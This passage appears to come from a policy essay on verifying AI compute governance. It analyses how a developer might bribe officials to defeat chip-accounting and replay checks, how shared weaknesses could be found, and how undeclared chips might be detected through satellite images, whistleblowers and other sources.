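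The developer will look for the cheapest group of people who can together defeat every check. Here it needs to bribe only one person, either the official who keeps the list or the one who reports the result. The agency could have each team publish its own findings and ask inspectors from rival states to count the chips together. But the developer could still bribe the guard and the official who chooses the samples, who together can defeat all three checks. Choosing the samples with a public random number that nobody can predict or influence would eliminate that official's role. The developer would then have to bribe someone who could make the replays fail.

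Some shared weaknesses don't involve an official. If the replay cluster and the developer use chips from the same manufacturer, a back door in those chips could defeat both replay and attestation. Two inspectors from different agencies may answer to the same minister. A single contractor may maintain the taps, the meters and the cameras. The agency should also test the whole system by secretly arranging a false report and giving one member of staff permission to help it pass the checks. If that person succeeds alone, the checks share a weakness that isn't on the list.

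### Chips that nobody has listed

Signed records, like compute accounting, cover only known chips. Chips in an undeclared building may have genuine keys and working security features, but no verifier will request their records.

The agency needs evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's list. A directory of chip owners like Shavit's would help, although a bribed clerk could alter that too. Baker and colleagues suggest satellite images, public information, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work as extra sources. If 40 people know what the undeclared building contains and each independently has a one-in-20 chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. A developer that hires only loyal staff and pays them all well could bring that chance much closer to zero.
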